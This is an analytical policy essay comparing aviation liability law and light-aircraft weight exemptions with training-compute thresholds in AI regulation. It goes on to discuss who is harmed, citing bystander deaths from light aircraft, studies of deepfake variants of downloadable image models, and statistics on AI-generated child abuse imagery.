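Many accidents depend on what both the maker and the user do. *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (Helland and Tabarrok, 2008) presents a simple model of this. An accident causes a loss *L*. The maker bears a share *s* of it, between 0 and 1, and the user bears the rest, 1 − *s*. If a precaution reduces the chance of an accident by *p*, it saves society *pL* on average, but it saves the maker only *spL* and the user only (1 − *s*)*pL*. Both would take every worthwhile precaution only if each bore the whole loss, which is impossible because their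 shares add up to 1.

In an example with invented figures, an accident would cost £100,000. A yearly inspection that costs the owner £600 and cuts the chance of an accident by one percentage point is worth having, because it saves £1,000 on average. A stronger bolt that costs the maker £300 and cuts the chance by half a point is also worth having, because it saves £500 on average.

| Who bears the loss | Does the maker fit the bolt? | Does the owner inspect? |
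|---|---|---|
| Maker bears all of it | Yes, £300 to save £500 | No, £600 to save nothing |
| Owner bears all of it | No, £300 to save nothing | Yes, £600 to save £1,000 |
| Half each | No, £300 to save £250 | No, £600 to save £500 |

Splitting the loss evenly gives the worst result here, because neither party saves enough to act.

The law can do better by making payment depend on conduct. If the maker pays only when the bolt is too weak, the maker will fit the stronger one. The owner then bears any remaining loss and has a reason to inspect. This works only if a court can tell which bolt was strong enough. UK law partly takes this approach, since the maker pays only for defects and a court can reduce damages if the claimant was also at fault.

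Liability also affects how much people use a product. Helland and Tabarrok cite the economist Steven Shavell, who found that when makers pay for every accident, users tend to use the product too much because they don't bear the full cost of the risk. When makers have no liability, users have a reason to limit their use to an efficient level.

The model has limits when applied to flying. A pilot killed in a crash cannot benefit from damages, so pilots have a strong reason to avoid serious accidents regardless of the law. Even without the threat of a lawsuit, buyers may pay more for a stronger bolt, but only if they can tell it is stronger. The model also leaves out people on the ground, who can do almost nothing to protect themselves.

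In work from the 1980s, Shavell also compared liability with safety regulation. Liability works better when the people creating a risk understand it better than officials do, and it costs little to administer when accidents are rare. Regulation works better when those responsible could not pay for the harm or are likely to escape a lawsuit. He concluded that using both is often best. A small maker with a novel microlight probably knows its design better than the CAA would, which favours liability, but may be unable to pay a large award.

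### The American limit of 1994

By the 1980s, liability heavily burdened US makers of light aircraft. *Tort Reform & GARA* (Rodriguez, 2005) reports that from 1978, annual sales fell from about 18,000 aircraft to 928 in 1994, while the industry's liability costs rose from $24 million to more than $200 million in 1992. Aircraft last for decades, and people could sue a company over any aircraft it had ever made. Cessna stopped making piston-engined aeroplanes in 1986, but over the next eight years it spent almost $25 million a year defending lawsuits, including at least one over a 47-year-old aeroplane.

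Many of these cases had little to do with faulty products. Another manufacturer, Beech, reviewed 203 crashes over four years. Official investigators had blamed none of them on design or manufacture, yet Beech spent an average of $530,000 defending each claim. Opponents of reform, mainly trial lawyers and consumer groups, replied that the industry was exaggerating. They attributed falling sales to recessions, a shrinking number of pilots and a glut of aircraft from the late 1970s, and pointed out that Cessna and Beech were still profitable.

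Congress sided with the industry and passed the General Aviation Revitalization Act (GARA) in 1994. For aircraft with fewer than 20 seats that do not fly scheduled services, the Act bars lawsuits against the manufacturer over accidents more than 18 years after the aircraft's delivery. A replacement part has its own 18-year limit, much as a component has its own limit under the British rules. But the American limit also ends negligence claims against the manufacturer, while the British ten-year limit ends only strict liability.

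There are four exceptions:

- People outside the aircraft can still sue.
- Patients on board for emergency medical treatment can still sue.
- A manufacturer has to honour any written warranty that runs for longer than 18 years.
- A manufacturer loses its protection if it knowingly misled the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, or withheld information that it had to report.

Rodriguez gives an example of the last exception. A Bell helicopter built in 1976 crashed in 1998 when part of its tail rotor failed, killing four people. Bell had not told the FAA about at least five military crashes involving the same part, and a Californian appeal court allowed the lawsuit to proceed.

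Two arguments persuaded Congress. The first was that pilots wanted the law, even though they were giving up their own right to sue. Their association put support at 92 per cent, and many pilots feared that liability was making aircraft more expensive and holding back improvements. The second was that the FAA already regulated light aircraft closely. It approved every design and manufacturing process, required yearly inspections and could order repairs to an entire fleet. Legislators reasoned that a fault those checks missed would usually come to light within 18 years.

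With GARA, Congress removed liability for older aircraft but kept official approval. The UK later did roughly the opposite for single-seaters, removing official approval but keeping liability. Neither country tried removing both. An aircraft with no official certificate, such as an SSDR, would not qualify for the American limit, because GARA covers only FAA-certified aircraft.

### Accidents in aircraft past the limit

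GARA offered an unusual chance to study users' behaviour separately from makers'. When the law shifts liability from makers to users, both normally respond, so the accident rate shows only the combined effect. But GARA affected only aircraft that were at least 18 years old, and their makers could no longer change the design. Any response had to come from owners and pilots, through how they looked after the aircraft and flew them.

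Helland and Tabarrok used this in their 2008 working paper, which covers 1982 to 2003. They linked the US aircraft register to official accident records and analysed a weighted sample of 20,000 aircraft. They tested whether the accident risk of aircraft over 18 years old changed relative to that of younger aircraft after the Act. They allowed for differences between models, years of manufacture and calendar years, and for the gradual effect of age. In a second test, they used only the years after the Act and examined whether accident risk changed when aircraft turned 18.

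The estimates depend on how accident risk normally changes as aircraft age, so the paper uses several assumptions. The table gives the estimated change in the chance of an accident once the owner could no longer sue the manufacturer.

| Assumed effect of age | 1982 to 2003 | After the Act only |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | −19.1% | −6.5% |
| Curve with one bend | −11.2% | −11.6% |
| Curve with two bends | −10.0% | −9.0% |
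| Two bends, different from age 18 | −12.0% | −8.9% |

They preferred the second row, which in the full sample means a fall of a little under one accident per thousand aircraft a year, from about seven. When they pretended that the law had begun in 1987, the effect disappeared, which suggests that it did not come simply from aircraft reaching 18. A narrower comparison of aircraft aged 17 and 19 gave a fall of about 15 per cent, but this was not statistically significant.

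The published version, Helland and Tabarrok (2012), reached the same general conclusion. Tabarrok's Marginal Revolution post *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* gives the paper's main estimate as a 13.6 per cent reduction in the chance of an accident.

#### What owners and pilots did differently

The working paper has evidence that people used the affected aircraft less and more cautiously. The share of aircraft in active use fell by about 5 per cent. Night flying, which is more dangerous, fell by about two thirds, though it had made up only 13 per cent of flying hours. The evidence that total flying hours fell was weak, and the survey covered only two years after the Act.

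Safety precautions were harder to measure, because the details appear only in accident reports, and careful pilots have fewer accidents. Helland and Tabarrok therefore looked at accidents that officials blamed entirely on the weather, which should affect careful and careless pilots more evenly. In that group, the share of recorded precautions that pilots and owners had taken rose by about 10 per cent. They were more likely to wear seat belts, file flight plans and have had an inspection in the past year.

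Some of the improvement therefore came from less flying. The study measures accidents per registered aircraft, not per hour in the air. If 5 per cent fewer aircraft fly and nothing else changes, accidents fall by roughly 5 per cent, which could be more than a third of the total effect. That reduction is real, but it doesn't make the remaining flights safer, and the owners of the aircraft that stop flying lose the use of them.

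It is also unclear how much serious accidents fell. In the working paper, minor accidents fell by nearly 100 per cent, a result Helland and Tabarrok considered too large to trust, while accidents that badly damaged or destroyed the aircraft did not fall. But Tabarrok's summary of the published version reports a notable decline in both minor and major accidents that did not involve mechanical failure. The working paper's estimate that the law saved 58 lives a year assumes that deaths fell in line with accidents, which its own breakdown by severity doesn't support.

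People other than owners and pilots may also have become more careful. Rodriguez reports that claimants turned to suing maintenance shops and aircraft rental firms, and that insurance premiums tripled for some of these businesses. If mechanics faced more lawsuits, they had a new reason to do better work. Better maintenance probably isn't the main explanation, because accidents without mechanical failure declined, but it could account for some of the effect.

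### Higher prices and older aircraft

Liability can also affect safety through the price of new aircraft. Nelson and Drews (2008), in *Strict Product Liability and Safety*, report that American manufacturers' liability expenses rose by 775 per cent between 1976 and 1986, and that this reduced sales of new light aircraft by 90 per cent. Owners kept flying their old aircraft. Nelson and Drews estimate that the ageing of the fleet raised the accident rate by 25 to 35 per cent between 1981 and 2000.

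By raising prices, liability rules meant to make products safer also led more people to buy homebuilt aircraft, which have more accidents and more deaths than factory-built ones.

The accident rate fell over those two decades, from 10.67 accidents per 100,000 flying hours in 1983 to 6.56 in 2002, according to official figures given by Rodriguez. The estimate by Nelson and Drews implies that it would have been lower still with a younger fleet. How much liability raised the rate depends on why sales collapsed. If recessions and the glut of the late 1970s caused part of the collapse, as GARA's opponents argued, they also caused part of the fleet's ageing.

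Nelson and Drews's results are compatible with those of Helland and Tabarrok, who studied how people treat an aircraft they already have rather than which aircraft they end up flying. Both papers suggest that making manufacturers pay more does not always reduce accidents. Official approval also adds to the price of a new aircraft, so it may also affect which aircraft people fly. If deregulation made new microlights cheaper, as the BMAA had hoped, and new microlights are safer than old ones, the lower prices would have improved safety by leading some people to fly newer aircraft.

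### New designs

Neither study shows how makers design aircraft when nobody can sue them. Helland and Tabarrok studied aircraft whose designers had expected to face lawsuits, and GARA still left makers liable for a new aircraft's first 18 years. In the model, a maker that bears none of the loss has no reason to fit the stronger bolt unless buyers will pay for it.

Unison Industries, which made ignition systems, was developing a better electronic one before 1985 but decided not to sell it. An executive told Congress that the company feared the new system would make its older products look unsafe in court. After GARA, Unison spent $3.4 million on development and equipment to bring the technology to market, and said it would not have done so without the Act. Unison had a stake in the law, but its reasoning makes sense, because GARA left it liable for the new system while protecting it from many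 claims over the old one.

Lawsuits can also expose a bad design, as the history of the Beech Bonanza suggests. Early Bonanzas had a V-shaped tail that was prone to failures, which usually killed the people on board. Rodriguez writes that Beech resisted acknowledging the defect for more than 25 years, and did so only after two prominent court cases and a failed attempt to suppress a critical FAA report. Those 25 years exceed GARA's 18-year limit. Rodriguez thinks that GARA's exception for makers who mislead the regulator would probably have allowed the lawsuits anyway, but the exception works only where makers have to report safety problems. According to the Civil Aviation Authority, reporting them was not mandatory for British microlights in 2020.

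The people who lost the right to sue under GARA also had unusually good reasons to be careful. Pilots risk their own lives, and they have training and a great deal of safety information. Helland and Tabarrok warned that users of other products might not respond the same way if makers' liability were reduced.

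## Weight limits for aircraft and compute thresholds for AI models

An exemption needs a limit that makers can check themselves, ideally before they build anything. The UK defines its exempt microlights by mass and stalling speed, while AI laws that sort models by size mostly use training compute. These measures are proxies for the harm an aircraft or model could do. A given mass and stalling speed indicate the same potential harm over time, but developers can train a more capable model with the same compute each year.

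### What mass and stalling speed measure

The damage an aircraft does when it hits something depends largely on its kinetic energy, which is half its mass multiplied by the square of its speed. Stalling speed is a natural speed to use, because it is about the slowest at which a pilot can land in a field after an engine failure. The SSDR limit on stalling speed is 35 knots, or 18 metres per second. At that speed, a 300 kg aircraft has about 49 kilojoules (kJ) of kinetic energy, the same as a 1,500 kg car at about 18 miles an hour.

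| Landplane | Maximum mass | Maximum stalling speed | Energy at that speed | Permit to Fly? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSDR | 300 kg | 35 knots | 49 kJ | No |
| Amateur-built SSDR with a permit before 2003 | 390 kg | 35 knots | 63 kJ | No |
| Two-seat microlight, limit before 2021 | 450 kg | 35 knots | 73 kJ | Yes |
| Microlight of approved design, since 2021 | 600 kg | 45 knots | 161 kJ | Yes |

An approved microlight at the 2021 limits has 3.3 times the kinetic energy of an SSDR. Doubling the mass doubles the energy, and the extra 10 knots raises it by another 65 per cent.

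Aircraft can hit the ground much faster than their stalling speed. A 300 kg aircraft that dives into the ground at 70 knots has about 195 kJ of kinetic energy, more than a 600 kg aircraft that lands at 45 knots. The risk also depends on how often aircraft crash and who is underneath. But at any given speed, a 300 kg aircraft will always have half the kinetic energy of a 600 kg one, regardless of advances in technology.

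### Why the exemption stayed at 300 kg

Lighter aircraft are less dangerous for physical reasons, but those reasons don't determine a limit of exactly 300 kg. That figure came from the boundary of European law, and the CAA declined to raise it for lack of evidence.

The Civil Aviation Authority's *Consultation* (2019), on a plan to bring heavier light aircraft under national rules, reported that a review of incident data had found no significant safety issue. Of 1,379 responses, 91 per cent favoured the plan. The regulator's reply, *Bringing new light aircraft between 450-600kg under national regulation* (2020), called the existing 450 kg boundary "arbitrary" and noted that it restricted how much fuel and load an aircraft could carry. Some respondents thought that existing microlights could already fly safely at 600 kg.

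The CAA first planned to raise the limit only for two-seaters, so that the SSDR exemption would not change. By 2021 it had decided to include single-seaters with an approved design as well, but to keep the limit for unapproved ones at 300 kg. The CAA wrote that letting SSDRs weigh up to 600 kg would have "safety risk implications" and would need a new analysis of the exemption and another public consultation, which it considered outside the project's scope.

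The CAA never found that a 400 kg SSDR would be too dangerous. Its incident review covered aircraft that would still need a permit, so it was poor evidence about aircraft without one. The CAA was similarly careful with gliders, which it left out of the change partly because reclassification would have unintentionally removed airworthiness checks for new two-seat designs.

### Estimating training compute

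During training, a language model processes text in pieces called tokens, which are words or parts of words, and a program adjusts the model's weights, also called parameters. A common approximation for the work involved is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

The 6 is the approximate number of operations each parameter takes part in per token. About two of these, a multiplication and an addition, happen when the model makes a prediction, and about four more happen when the program works out how to adjust the weights. For models that use only a fraction of their parameters on each token, only the active parameters count.

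A model with 8 billion parameters is small enough to run on a good home computer. Training it on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²), or about 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP.

Developers can also estimate training compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their top speed and the share of that speed they reached. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) accept either method if the estimate is accurate to within 30 per cent. The number of parameters alone is a poor guide to compute. In the guidelines' examples, a model with 3.8 billion parameters took 7.5 × 10²² FLOP, while one with 600 million took 1.3 × 10²³ because its developer trained it on eleven times as much text.

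### The legal thresholds

The EU's AI Act has two levels. Under the Commission's guidelines, a model normally counts as general-purpose if it took more than 10²³ FLOP to train and can generate language, or turn text into images or video. Its provider must keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, although open-source providers are exempt from the documentation duties under certain conditions. The compute figure is only an indication. A model that just transcribes speech isn't covered even at 10²⁴ FLOP, while an unusually versatile model can be covered below 10²³.

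Above the higher level of 10²⁵ FLOP, the Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk", and the provider must also test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

American states set their thresholds higher. California's SB 53, enacted in 2025, covers models above 10²⁶ operations. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reports that the law took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act uses the same figure and takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026), all developers above the threshold must publish transparency reports and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Those with yearly revenue above $500 million must also register with the state and publish a safety framework. Illinois has passed a similar law, which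 the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with the other two.

The 8-billion-parameter example is above only the lowest of these thresholds.

| Rule | Threshold (FLOP) | Example model, at 7.2 × 10²³ |
|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose model | 10²³ | 7 times above |
| EU, presumed systemic risk | 10²⁵ | 14 times below |
| California, SB 53 | 10²⁶ | 139 times below |
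| New York, RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | 139 times below |

None of these laws requires official approval before release, even for the largest models. Under them, a developer can already publish the example model without approval, much as a British designer can sell an SSDR. A new exemption from prior approval would therefore change little in these places. Liability is the more important question for a sub-threshold model, and the thresholds don't settle it. The Commission states that its guidelines do not apply to EU liability law.

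The amendments of July 2026 left the European figures in place. The law firm Steptoe reports that the amending regulation gave companies more time to comply with the rules on high-risk AI systems but did not suspend the duties on general-purpose models. The EU's AI Office gained its enforcement powers over those models on 2 August and sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

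In the United States, Congress could still override the state laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House draft from June that would do so for three years. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that a Senate draft would also override state laws, but would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models. That power would be much closer to prior approval than anything in the state laws. Congress had passed no general law on private AI systems by 4 November, according to the Chinese-language news report *紐約AI監管開第一槍！新安全法上路，OpenAI、Anthropic面臨嚴格審查* (張, 2026).

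### Why the same compute buys more capability

Lawmakers chose compute because it combines a model's size and the amount of its training data in one number, and because developers can estimate it before training starts. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) defends compute as an objective, though indirect, measure of risk that lets regulators act early. But the link between compute and capability changes over time, for at least four reasons.

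#### Better algorithms

Researchers keep finding ways to train models more efficiently. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 every year.

Even the slowest of those rates is fast compared with lawmaking. The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP dates from 2023. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, it falls 27-fold in three years, to about 3.7 × 10²³ FLOP. By that estimate, a developer using 2026 methods could make the 8-billion-parameter example more capable than a 2023 model trained at the EU threshold. At the fastest rate, this would have taken less than eight months. The calculation is only a rough guide, because these rates may not apply equally to small models, which can store fewer facts.

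#### Training on a stronger model's outputs

A developer can train a small model on a larger model's answers, a technique called distillation. The small model gains some of the larger one's ability at a fraction of the cost.

The European Commission counts only part of this compute towards the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold. A developer must include the compute used to generate private training data, even for answers it later discards, but not the compute used to train the larger model. Suppose a model with a trillion active parameters, trained with 10²⁶ FLOP, generates 100 billion tokens for the example model. Generation takes about two operations per parameter per token, so this adds 2 × 10²³ FLOP. The example model's total rises to 9.2 × 10²³ FLOP, less than a tenth of the threshold, although it has benefited from a model trained with ten times the threshold. If the generated text is publicly available,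 the developer need not count even the compute used to generate it.

Leaving out public text is reasonable because developers often cannot tell whether a person or a model wrote it. Counting the larger model's training in full would also be odd, because thousands of small models might learn from the same large one. But these choices mean the official figure can greatly understate the compute that contributed to a model's abilities.

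#### Longer reasoning

Many models answer hard questions better if they work through more steps first, or if they make several attempts and choose the best. This takes more computing power when someone uses the model, but no more during training. *Beyond Training* (2026) gives the example of an ability that would need 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers at once, but perhaps only 10²⁴ in one that reasons at length. All the thresholds it reviews are based only on training compute.

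*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) proposes a score that is a weighted sum of the logarithms of the compute used in training and in use. That could work for a company that runs its own model and can measure the compute each answer takes. The developer of an open-weight model can't measure this, because users decide how long to let the model run, so the score would have to be based on a generous estimate.

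#### Added tools

Users can also connect a model to a search engine, a collection of documents or a program that runs code. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists document retrieval among the techniques that can greatly change a model's risk without further training.

The weight limits still apply after an owner modifies an aircraft, so an owner who fits a heavier engine and takes it above 300 kg loses the exemption. An AI model below a compute threshold would stay below it after a user gave it powerful tools, because the tools don't change its training compute.

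### How far open and small models trail

All this affects how soon freely available models catch up with the best private ones. The research group Epoch AI tracks models on an index that combines many benchmarks, or standard tests. In May 2026, it found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by four months on average since January. An earlier estimate was three months, so the gap has hardly changed. The gap was wider in computer security, where Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at six to seven months in October.

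Averages like these depend on the method. *How far behind are open models?* instead records when the first closed model and the first open model reached a given score on a test. For instance, DeepSeek's R1 matched several of OpenAI's o1-preview scores about 4.3 months later. This approach is simple, but it relies on all the important models having been tested on every benchmark, which is seldom true.

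The best open-weight models can be very large, and some may be above the legal thresholds, so smaller models are a more useful comparison for sub-threshold models. In 2025, Epoch AI found that models that run on a single gaming graphics card costing under $2,500 matched the best models in the world from 6 to 12 months earlier. Epoch AI warned that developers may tune small models to do well on particular benchmarks, so the real lag could be somewhat longer.

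Models of this size will usually be below the EU's higher threshold. A 30-billion-parameter model, which fits on such a card if its weights are compressed, would take about 6.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train on 36 trillion tokens, the largest amount of text in the Commission's examples. If the 2025 pattern continues, an exemption for everything under 10²⁵ FLOP would cover models that match the current frontier on many tests within about a year. Officials who thought today's best models needed supervision would then be exempting similarly capable ones without having decided to do so.

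### Capability tests

Regulators could instead test what a model can do. The AI Act already does this in principle, because its legal criterion for systemic risk is capability, and compute only creates a presumption. A provider whose model exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP can try to rebut that presumption with benchmark results, and the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold if it has equivalent capabilities or impact. The Commission will not accept a provider's safety measures as a reason to avoid the classification. That makes particular sense for open-weight models, since users can remove many of those measures.

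Capability is more closely related to harm than compute is, but it is much harder to measure than an aircraft's mass. A developer can test a model's capability only after training it, but can calculate the compute in advance. Tests also cover only the dangers that someone has thought of. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* concludes for this reason that tests should not be the main trigger for restrictions, though they can help regulators decide where to set a compute threshold.

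Another problem is that a developer seeking an exemption would want its model to score low on dangerous skills, whereas developers usually want high scores. It could get low scores by giving the model too little time or too few tools. Some microlight makers quote optimistic stalling speeds, which is a milder version of the same problem.

The stalling test at least has a fixed procedure, which puts the aircraft in its least favourable condition. A capability test for open-weight models would need equally demanding conditions, with good tools, plenty of reasoning time and some further training, because users can add all of these after release. Such testing is expensive and its methods are still unsettled. In 2025 the Commission expected outside evaluators to use inconsistent methods at first. A small developer might find the test a bigger burden than the duties it was trying to avoid.

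### Numbers of users

A threshold could also depend on how many people use a model. Annex XIII of the AI Act lists reach among the grounds for designating a model as having systemic risk, and presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market once it is available to 10,000 registered business users there.

Counting users works best for models that customers reach through a company's own service. Nobody registers to use a downloaded copy of an open-weight model, and download counts miss the copies that users pass on. The number of users is also unknown until after release, when it is too late to withhold the weights. User numbers can help to estimate the total harm from common faults, but a single user may be enough for a rare and serious misuse.

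The revenue test in the New York law measures the developer's finances rather than the model's risk. A company with revenue of $500 million a year can afford to write safety reports, but a model isn't less dangerous because its developer has less money.

### Revising thresholds on a schedule

Lawmakers could keep compute as the measure and change the number regularly. The Commission can already amend the AI Act's thresholds through a delegated act, which doesn't require the full EU legislative process, but it has been slow to do so. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany wanted a higher figure to ease the burden on their own companies. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for that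 year. But Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, noted that in April the Commission had still not committed to a change, even though tens of models would soon pass 10²⁵ FLOP.

Governments want to raise the threshold, even though better algorithms are a reason to lower it, because the AI Act is aimed at the most advanced models of the day. As developers spend more on training, models that are no longer among the leaders exceed 10²⁵ FLOP, so the figure has to go up. An exemption modelled on SSDRs could not use the same figure for long, because it is meant to pick out products that are safe enough to leave alone. Its threshold would have to come down as algorithms improve, unless society's defences improve as quickly as the models do.

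A formula for lowering the threshold automatically would be difficult to set. If officials started at 10²⁵ and divided the threshold by three each year, it would reach 3.7 × 10²³ after three years and cover a newly trained copy of the example model. If they divided by 60, it would cover such a copy after one year. The estimates of progress differ too widely to justify either rate.

Regular reviews are more realistic. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to consider each year, starting by January 2027, whether the law's definitions need updating, although only the legislature can change them. Reviews would need to be quick, and the UK took three years to review and introduce the 600 kg limit. An exemption could also expire unless officials renew it, so a delay would restore the checks instead of letting the exemption cover more capable models. Testing a few of the strongest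 models just below the threshold before each renewal would cost far less than testing every small model.

Older models would still be a problem, because a model published under an old threshold can become more capable years later if someone gives it better tools or a better method of reasoning. The amateur-built single-seaters that kept the old 390 kg limit, by contrast, have not become more dangerous since.

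## Who gets hurt: pilots, bystanders and people harmed through AI

Limits on mass and stalling speed restrict how much damage a microlight can do, but the case for exempting it also depends on whom it can hurt. A single-seater mainly endangers its pilot, who chose to fly, knows the danger and controls the aircraft. Many people who run an AI model on their own computer are in a similar position, but the best-documented harms from small open models are to people who may never have used one.

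### Why society lets pilots take risks

When Podger and Rapson reviewed recreational flying, British airlines had gone years without a fatal accident, while private flying killed people every year. They argued that the two should not have to meet the same standard. The people who face most of the danger in private flying have chosen it and can do a lot to control it, and the challenge is part of the appeal. Citing research from 1981, they wrote that society may accept about 1,000 times as much risk from a dangerous sport as from a hazard people don't choose.

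Other British regulators take a similar view. The Health and Safety Executive publishes guidance on organising sport but doesn't try to stop individuals from taking risks that endanger nobody else. The Maritime and Coastguard Agency controls pleasure boats much less tightly than commercial ships.

Consent means little unless people know what they are consenting to. Podger and Rapson considered the pilot of a private flight the person who best understands its risks and can best manage them. This is less true of an SSDR than of most aircraft, because nobody independent has checked the design or measured the stalling speed, though a buyer can easily find out that these checks were not done.

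The reviewers also concluded that private flying seemed no more dangerous than other pastimes, which is harder to accept. They compared 137 deaths in general aviation between 2013 and 2018 with 367 deaths from submersion in water over the same period. Most of the people who died in the water had probably entered it by choice. But the reviewers did not allow for the number of people taking part, and far more people swim than fly, so the risk to each person is probably much higher in flying. The argument from consent can still hold when the risk is high, as long as the people exposed to it have agreed to it.

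### The European risk hierarchy

To decide who needs protection, Podger and Rapson used a ranking from a 2012 working paper by the European Aviation Safety Agency. It lists six groups, from those whose safety depends most on the authorities to those who can do most to look after themselves.

| Group, in order of protection | Part in an SSDR flight |
|---|---|
| Uninvolved third parties | May be underneath |
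| Fare-paying passengers | None: the flight must be non-commercial |
| Involved third parties, such as airport ground workers | May be close by on the airfield |
| Aircrew and others who fly for work | None: the flight must be non-commercial |
| Passengers on private flights | None: there is only one seat |
| Private pilots | Fly the aircraft |

The authorities have to ensure an acceptable level of safety for the first two groups, which they do through extensive regulation. People further down the list have more choice about taking part and so accept more of the responsibility. Passengers on private flights rank above the pilot because they usually cannot judge the aircraft or control the flight.

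The SSDR exemption removes three of the six groups. One seat rules out passengers, and the ban on commercial flights rules out paying customers and people flying for a living. That leaves the pilot, people on the ground and, if there is a collision, people in other aircraft. The rules of the air, which still apply to SSDRs, deal with collisions.

The UK uses the same approach for experimental aircraft. Designers can test a new aircraft of up to 2,000 kg without the usual prior approval, but they may not carry passengers or cargo or fly over congested areas, and they must assess the risk to third parties. These aircraft can be more than six times as heavy as an SSDR, so it makes sense to control where they fly as well as who is on board.

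The hierarchy also depends on who counts as uninvolved. Podger and Rapson treated passengers as participants, along with anyone who knowingly goes to a place where people are doing risky flying. They accepted that this might be controversial. A person going up for the first time in a friend's aeroplane may have little idea how the risk compares with an airliner's. The reviewers considered making passengers sign a written warning, but decided it would protect the regulator more than the passenger. Click-through warnings shown before users download an AI model may have the same weakness.

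### Bystanders killed by light aircraft

Podger and Rapson reviewed 687 general aviation accidents between 1978 and July 2019 and listed five in which uninvolved third parties died. There were 16 such deaths, 11 of them at the Shoreham air show in 2015.

| Year | Place | Aircraft | Uninvolved people killed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | Fordingbridge, Hampshire | Microlight | 1 |
| 1987 | The Solent, off Hampshire | Light aeroplane, which hit a yacht | 2 |
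| 1998 | Long Mynd, Shropshire | Glider | 1 |
| 2009 | Long Marston, Warwickshire | Gyroplane | 1 |
| 2015 | Shoreham, West Sussex | Former military jet | 11 |

The footnote excluding microlights, gliders and gyroplanes from the review's safety record also applies to the 687 accidents, yet three of the five accidents that killed bystanders involved those aircraft. Either the reviewers searched more widely for bystander deaths than for other accidents, or the footnote is wrong. Dividing five by 687 therefore doesn't give a meaningful rate, and it is unclear how thoroughly anyone looked for bystanders killed by microlights.

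Excluding Shoreham, there were only five deaths in more than 41 years, or about one every eight years. For comparison, the reviewers noted that 235 pedestrians died in transport accidents in 2018.

The one microlight on the list hit a school fete. Its pilot had refused to fly past the fete, for safety and legal reasons, but had landed in a neighbouring field to attend. When he left, he had 335 metres to clear a 50-foot oak, and the minimum in the aircraft's manual was 180. The microlight climbed quickly at first, then levelled off, passed beside the tree and sank into the stalls. The pilot and eight spectators went to hospital, and one of the spectators died. *Accident Flexiform Sky Sails Gemini Striker G-MMXX*, a user-written entry on Aviation Safety Network, lists two people on board, so the microlight was apparently not a single-seater.

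Investigators found no major fault in that aircraft that predated the crash. The Solent pilot had probably flown into cloud without the training for it, and the Long Mynd glider struck a woman walking beside the landing strip. An airworthiness inspection would probably not have saved any of these people. This supports the CAA's view that it could drop inspections of single-seaters without putting many bystanders at risk.

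The list includes no single-seat microlights, and the SSDR accidents described earlier injured only pilots, if anyone. But the list covers deaths and not injuries, it stops in 2019, and the deregulated class was small. If SSDRs killed an average of three bystanders every 12 years, there would still be a 5 per cent chance of no bystander deaths between the 2007 exemption and July 2019. The record therefore rules out little more than a rate above one bystander death every four years.

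Bystander deaths are also likely to be rare because almost anything that brings a microlight down on someone endangers the pilot too, so pilots who look after themselves also protect the people below. Someone who uses an AI model to hurt another person usually takes no comparable physical risk.

### Deepfakes made with downloadable models

A deepfake is a realistic artificial image, video or recording of an identifiable person. Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025), in *Deepfakes on Demand*, studied downloadable models that people had adapted to make images of particular individuals. People adapt an image model this way by training a small add-on with pictures of the person. A home user can do this with as few as 20 pictures, about 15 minutes and a graphics card with 24 GB of memory.

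The researchers, from the Oxford Internet Institute, first collected every variant tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai, a website where people share image models. They then searched Civitai and a second site, Hugging Face, for variants of two popular model families, Stable Diffusion and Flux. After leaving out those that hardly anyone used, they read the names and descriptions of 15,349 variants to identify those meant to imitate real people.

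Researchers found almost 35,000 deepfake variants on two websites, and users had downloaded them almost 15 million times since November 2022. Of the 2,000 they examined more closely, 96 per cent targeted women, with no sign that the women had agreed. Some were global celebrities, but others were Instagram users with fewer than 10,000 followers. Many of the tags and descriptions pointed to sexual use, which both websites prohibit.

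Hawkins and colleagues generated no images, for ethical reasons, so they counted tools and downloads rather than victims. Someone who downloaded a variant may have made thousands of images with it or none. The study also leaves out variants that people share privately.

The most popular models in these families were Stable Diffusion 1.5, Stable Diffusion XL and Flux.1-Dev. The researchers don't give the models' training compute, but all three are very probably below the EU's higher threshold. They run on home computers, and Stable Diffusion first came out in 2022, before the EU chose a figure meant to pick out the most powerful models. It is less certain whether each exceeds the EU's lower threshold. So this is good evidence that models which would probably qualify for an exemption can harm people who had no part in using them.

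### AI-made images of child abuse

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) is a British charity that finds child sexual abuse imagery online and works to have it removed. According to its report *Harm without limits* (2026), IWF analysts identified 8,029 realistic AI-generated images and videos of child sexual abuse in 2025. Of these, 3,443 were videos, up from 13 in 2024. Analysts placed 65 per cent of the AI videos in the most severe category under UK law, compared with 43 per cent of other criminal videos.

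IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high as public backs clampdown* (2026) reports that the total was 14 per cent higher than in 2024. This implies a 2024 total of about 7,040, nearly all of it still images. The number of still images must then have fallen by about a third in 2025, to 4,586, and all the growth must have come from videos.

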